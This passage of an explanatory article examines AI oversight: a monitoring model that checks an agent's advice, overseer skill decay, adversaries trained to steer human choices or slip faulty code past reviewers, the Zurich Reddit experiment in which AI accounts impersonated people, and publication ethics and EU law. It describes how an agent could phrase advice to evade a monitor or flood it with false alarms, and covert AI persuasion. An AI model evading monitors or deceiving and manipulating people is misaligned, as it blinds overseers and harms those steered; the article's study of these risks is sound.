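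The warden worked less well in the hiring task, where the drop was 19 points and not statistically significant. It often flagged honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the file-access task, its false alarms did less harm because people usually offered the honest agent narrower access instead of refusing.

The warden was a weaker model than the agent it monitored, which matters if overseers will one day have to check systems more capable than any tool they trust. But the agent had no training against the warden. An adversary trained against people who have a warden could learn to phrase its advice so that the warden raises no alarm, or to trigger so many false alarms that people ignore them.

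AI help can also make oversight worse. Shi and colleagues gave raters three possible answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong when working alone, but rose from about 76% to 84% on questions it got right. With a second method, in which the model split the task into parts and mostly filled in the answers, people again corrected fewer of its errors. Both methods also made raters worse at recognizing detailed unsafe plans, with accuracy falling from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second.

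Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign raters to these conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The contrast with the warden still makes sense, because the warden commented on someone else's advice and left the decision to the person, while the assistants supplied answers, which drew people towards the model's mistakes. An overseer's tool should be tested mainly on cases where the AI system is wrong, since an improvement in average accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on those cases.

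### Watching the overseer's own decisions

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring overseers for signs of declining attention, such as shorter reviews or fewer disagreements with the agent. These signs are ambiguous, because an overseer may disagree less often when the agent has improved. An employer can avoid this ambiguity by planting errors and recording what share the overseer catches, which measures performance directly.

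Measuring how well one person catches errors requires planting many of them. If someone catches 80% of 20 errors in one month and 60% of 20 in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. With 50 errors a month, the same drop would be statistically significant. The planted errors should also resemble those that cause trouble. Someone who finds every planted typing mistake may still miss faults that only unusual inputs reveal, so the faults that fooled people in an adversarial study would make good test items.

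These tests don't require a model of the person, unlike the audits of users' choices described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are still a form of workplace surveillance. Employers could also turn the scores into performance targets, which might lead overseers to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

No remedy will last if overseeing AI erodes the skill it requires. Mitchell and colleagues' main thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves, so they become worse at noticing the agent's mistakes. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that operators of automated systems lose the skills they need for when the automation fails.

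*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new data, and some of its claims have more evidence than others. Studies it cites show that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems and that seeing a recommendation first influences their judgment. Research has also found that developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. These findings show that oversight is often poor, but not that it gets worse over time.

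The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills among people who use automation, but using a tool differs from supervising an agent. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. Their account of the tedium of approving an agent's requests relies partly on developers' written accounts of their own experience. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve work carelessly, and training on those approvals produces agents whose work is easier to approve carelessly. They call this loop "potential" and have not measured it as a whole.

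To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign programmers to spend all their time reviewing an agent's code, or to spend one day a week writing code without AI. Everyone would look for faults without AI help at the start and again after six months, following a few days' rest so that tiredness couldn't explain a decline. If scores fell from 80% to 70% in the first group and from 80% to 78% in the second, regular practice would have prevented a further 8-point drop.

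### Funding for the missing trials

AISI's Alignment Project offers funding for such work. Its cognitive science agenda includes trials of human auditors, ways to help them notice rare failures, and tests of whether pooling raters' judgments improves alignment. Voudouris and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, call for a wider research programme on weaknesses in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise.

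In the project's first round, AISI chose 60 of more than 800 applications, and cognitive science was among the fields it funded. According to AISI, grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In the cognitive-science agenda, AISI doesn't specifically ask for adversaries trained on models of human judgment, but a trial of human auditors could include such an adversary. Paying 200 programmers, in four groups of 50, £40 an hour for three hours would cost £24,000, so even the smallest grant could cover one round of testing.

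## Misuse, consent and publication

Training an adversary against code reviewers produces a program that can get faulty code past them. Such work is dual-use because an attacker could use the same program, unchanged, to exploit the weakness in human judgment that it reveals.

Software security partly solves a similar problem by delaying publication. People who find a flaw usually tell the developer first and publish once the developer has released a fix. Nobody can release a fix for human judgment, because each person has to learn the defence and remember it, and the effect of inoculation fades within weeks.

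Sometimes a weakness can be fixed by changing people's tools instead. If reviewers test programs only on easy inputs, their employer can install software that also tries unusual ones, and every reviewer benefits at once. Publishing a weakness is riskier when no such fix exists, for example when people believe false claims they cannot check.

### Arguments for and against open work

One argument for openness is that advertisers and platforms already test which version of a page gets more clicks or sales, on far more people than a laboratory can recruit. If researchers kept their findings secret, the testing would continue and the public would know less about it. But a company usually keeps its results to itself and may never learn why one version works better, while a published paper explains the weakness to everyone, including fraudsters who have no platform of their own. This is a good objection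 to publishing a trick that works in a single email, but a weaker one to publishing a reward schedule, which is useful only to someone who controls a person's rewards over many choices and can probably run such tests already.

Defenders also need to know what they are defending against. At least some of them need the means to train an adversary, because a remedy may fail against a retrained one. For the rest, a description of the weakness and a tested remedy are arguably enough.

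One argument against openness is that people can copy a program in seconds, whereas training reviewers takes months. This is less of a concern for the adversaries in the laboratory games. The one in the two-button game has four possible moves and can do nothing outside that game. To attack people in another setting, someone would have to collect new records, fit a new surrogate and train again. This limitation applies less to language models, because the same model can argue about almost anything.

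An effect too weak to matter to one person may matter across millions, and a profile of each person's weaknesses would let an attacker choose the easiest targets. Such profiles are currently poor at predicting how far an adversary can steer an individual, but that isn't a good reason to be careless with them, because an attacker who contacts a million people doesn't need to be right about each one.

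### What the researchers say about misuse

In CSIRO's news release, Amir Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". Jon Whittle, who directed the agency's data science division, added that organizations need to learn what these technologies can and can't do.

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that someone might use altered photographs like theirs in daily life to bias what people see or choose, and that automation could spread a small effect very widely. They didn't test any practical use. Their results suggest that an attack could make a politician's photo look slightly more like a cat, but they don't know whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy, which would matter much more.

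*Behind RaCaS* warns that hidden patterns can influence people in ways that conflict with their goals. It calls for research on how to use or guard against such methods and how to limit their misuse, which it terms "dark sludges". The competition's organizers see possible benefits in education and public health, and Hebrew University's announcement reports that they consider ethical frameworks essential.

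These statements identify a risk without estimating its size. That requires comparing the experiments with places where someone might use the method.

### How large the hazard is

The strongest steering results come from games that last a few minutes and pay a few cents. The experimenter controls every reward, records every choice and gives the player almost no other information. Players steered by RaCaS earned about 12% less. A loss that large would matter in someone's wages, but nobody has shown that the effect would be as large when people have more at stake and more time to notice the steering.

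Some commercial services resemble the button game. The operator of a mobile game can choose when to give prizes, and the operator of a delivery app can choose which drivers to offer each job or bonus. Operators see how each user responds and could fit a surrogate to those records. Users may never learn what another choice would have brought them. Unlike the players in the experiments, they can compare experiences and leave, although a driver who depends on the income may find leaving hard.

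Voting, choosing a medical treatment and buying a car are much less like the game, because people make these choices rarely and can consult friends, newspapers or competing sellers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in conditions closer to these. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

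The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044, so the covert effect could well be zero. If it is real, a service with ten million users could change 100,000 users' answers.

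*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise contrasts strong results in studies with a lack of evidence of large-scale AI persuasion in the real world. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so this absence is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment.

Kalla points out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This shouldn't reassure people who oversee AI, whose job often requires them to read an AI system's case for its own work, perhaps many times a day. Unlike players of the button game, they can protect themselves by running the code or asking a colleague. On the present evidence, publishing these adversaries seems to pose little hazard to the general public. The hazard is probably larger where one system controls most of what a person sees and can learn from that person's responses.

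### Consent, debriefing and limits on loss

Researchers who study steering usually have to withhold some information from participants. If players knew that a program was trained to steer them toward the left button, many would avoid it, and the experiment would measure their reaction to the warning.

One solution is authorized deception, in which people agree to take part in a study that will keep some facts from them until the end. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used this approach in conversations with AI agents that had hidden incentives. The researchers excluded extreme and illegal harms and obtained consent beforehand. Afterwards, they told participants about the agent's incentive and the study's purpose, and gave them contact details for the team and the ethics board.

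Debriefing can also repair damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose, but later corrections reversed the increase. A debriefing should therefore correct the specific falsehoods people heard, because a general statement that the model may have misled them leaves them to guess which claims were false. In a reward game, it could show players the full schedule of rewards, including those they missed.

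Some researchers do not ask participants for consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes when American rules allow consent to be waived. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, participants must also receive further information afterwards.

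*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) shows how limited debriefing can be. Its automated accounts, some of which posed as human, gave awards to Reddit users. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the situation unrealistic, and that private messages afterwards would mean little to people who no longer remembered the award. They planned instead to explain the experiment in a public post when the study was published. An unexpected award is a mild intervention, but many recipients may never see the post, and those who do will see it too late to keep their data out of the results.

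Sen and colleagues compare such experiments with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Those trials use the lowest dose needed to answer the question, and researchers can similarly limit how often, how strongly and for how long people face an adversary. They can also limit financial losses by topping up the earnings of anyone who made less than the control group's average. Players still have a reason to try if they learn of the top-up only after the game, and it costs very little when the game is played for cents.

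Ethical review of these experiments is harder because nobody knows before training which tactics an adversary will find. A committee can check everything an adversary with four possible moves could do, but it can't check every message an agent might write. If the agent writes its own messages, the researchers therefore need to restrict what it may claim and stop the experiment if it breaks those limits.

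Susceptibility profiles need protection after the experiment too. Researchers should store them apart from names and account numbers, delete them on a fixed date, and get separate consent for any other use. If the participants are employees, their employer should receive only group averages. Otherwise, the employer could use individual scores in performance reviews, even though the participants volunteered to help improve oversight.

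### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known failure of consent in this field took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted the plan for the study to a faculty ethics committee. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't legally binding.

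The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 without the knowledge of the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model compared them, and the software posted the winner. The comparing model stood in for the person whose opinion the researchers wanted to change.

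In one condition, another model read users' past posts to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that replies could be tailored to them. Its instructions falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. About 43% of the archived comments claimed a personal identity or experience. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful, but this didn't prevent the deceptions.

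The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They later apologized. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending formal legal demands.

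The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing publication would therefore be disproportionate. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. Its ethics committee said it would adopt stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The researchers decided not to publish.

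The bioethicist Samia Hurst gives a useful set of tests for research without consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Researchers may proceed without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from those responsible for the community, who on Reddit are the moderators.

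The experiment clearly failed the last test. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably disqualified it from the low-risk category as well, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen the impersonation. The claim that no other method would do is also doubtful. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on downloaded posts from the same forum, without posting anything. That method can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but an experiment with volunteers could have measured changes of opinion directly.

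Individual consent wouldn't have resolved every concern. The forum depends on people believing they are arguing with other people, and the experiment may have damaged that trust even for members who never received an AI reply. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation and a ban on AI accounts impersonating people in such forums.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

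The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. A breach of Article 5(1)(a) requires all of the following conditions, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, describes as cumulative:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
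3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, because the effect is enough. That could matter for a system that learned to mislead people while its developers were only training it to win approval.

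Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. A high learning rate is not one of the listed sources of vulnerability, so a service that picked its targets by computational phenotype would not breach point (b) on that ground alone, although it might breach point (a).

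The two-button game would not meet the Act's harm condition, since losing a few cents is hardly significant harm. RaCaS steered people as far as the trained adversary did, but it might not count as an AI system, because it only follows rules written by people and the Act's recitals exclude such software.

Article 2 of the Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) confirms that the general exceptions in Article 2 also apply to the prohibited practices.

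A laboratory study with an adversary built for the study seems safely exempt. An experiment like the one on Reddit is harder to classify, because its software existed only for research but ran on commercial language models and was used on members of the public. An exempt study must still obey data protection law, and Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

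The bans on manipulation and exploitation remain in force in late 2026. In June, the European Parliament announced that it had approved amendments simplifying other parts of the law (*AI Act*, 2026), and the EU's Council gave its final approval later that month. The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

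### What to release

A study of this kind produces findings, data, code and a trained adversary, and researchers can decide about each separately.

Withholding the findings is the hardest to justify, because without them nobody can check the work or build a defence. The best reason for a delay is that a short description of a weakness may be all an attacker needs. For instance, if reviewers overlook errors that only unusual inputs reveal, anyone who knows this can exploit it without a trained agent. A delay makes sense if someone can use the time to prepare a repair, such as a new testing tool, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

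Researchers can also withhold findings because of how they obtained them. The forum's moderators asked the University of Zurich to advise against publication, and NBC Miami quotes their argument that allowing it "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". Their concern about incentives is serious, but withdrawing the results did little to contain them. Retraction Watch linked to a copy of the draft that it had downloaded, and the comments remain public. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so other researchers can't use it to check whether tailoring made the replies more persuasive.

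Data need more caution when they describe identifiable people. A hundred anonymous button presses reveal little, but if they are linked to an account number they could become part of a profile. Conversations are harder to make anonymous because people mention their jobs, families and illnesses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing messages, sets a sensible example. The researchers removed identifiers and workplace details from the public data, and kept the identifiable records in restricted storage for a limited time. A surrogate fitted to one person should stay private for the same reason that person's profile should.

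Researchers usually have less reason to withhold code. Deep Q-learning is a standard method, and a program that runs a button game would be little help to an attacker. Code that profiles users from their old posts and sends them tailored replies is riskier to release because it would need few changes to work against new targets. Researchers could withhold that code and still publish the analysis and the experimental task.

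The trained adversary is the most dangerous item if it works outside the laboratory, because someone could use it immediately. The adversary for the two-button game poses little risk of this kind, and releasing it would let others repeat the experiment and run the missing comparisons. An adversary that gets faulty code past professional reviewers should stay on a server where approved researchers can test defences against it without copying it. The surrogate and the training code would need the same protection, since anyone who had both could train the adversary again.
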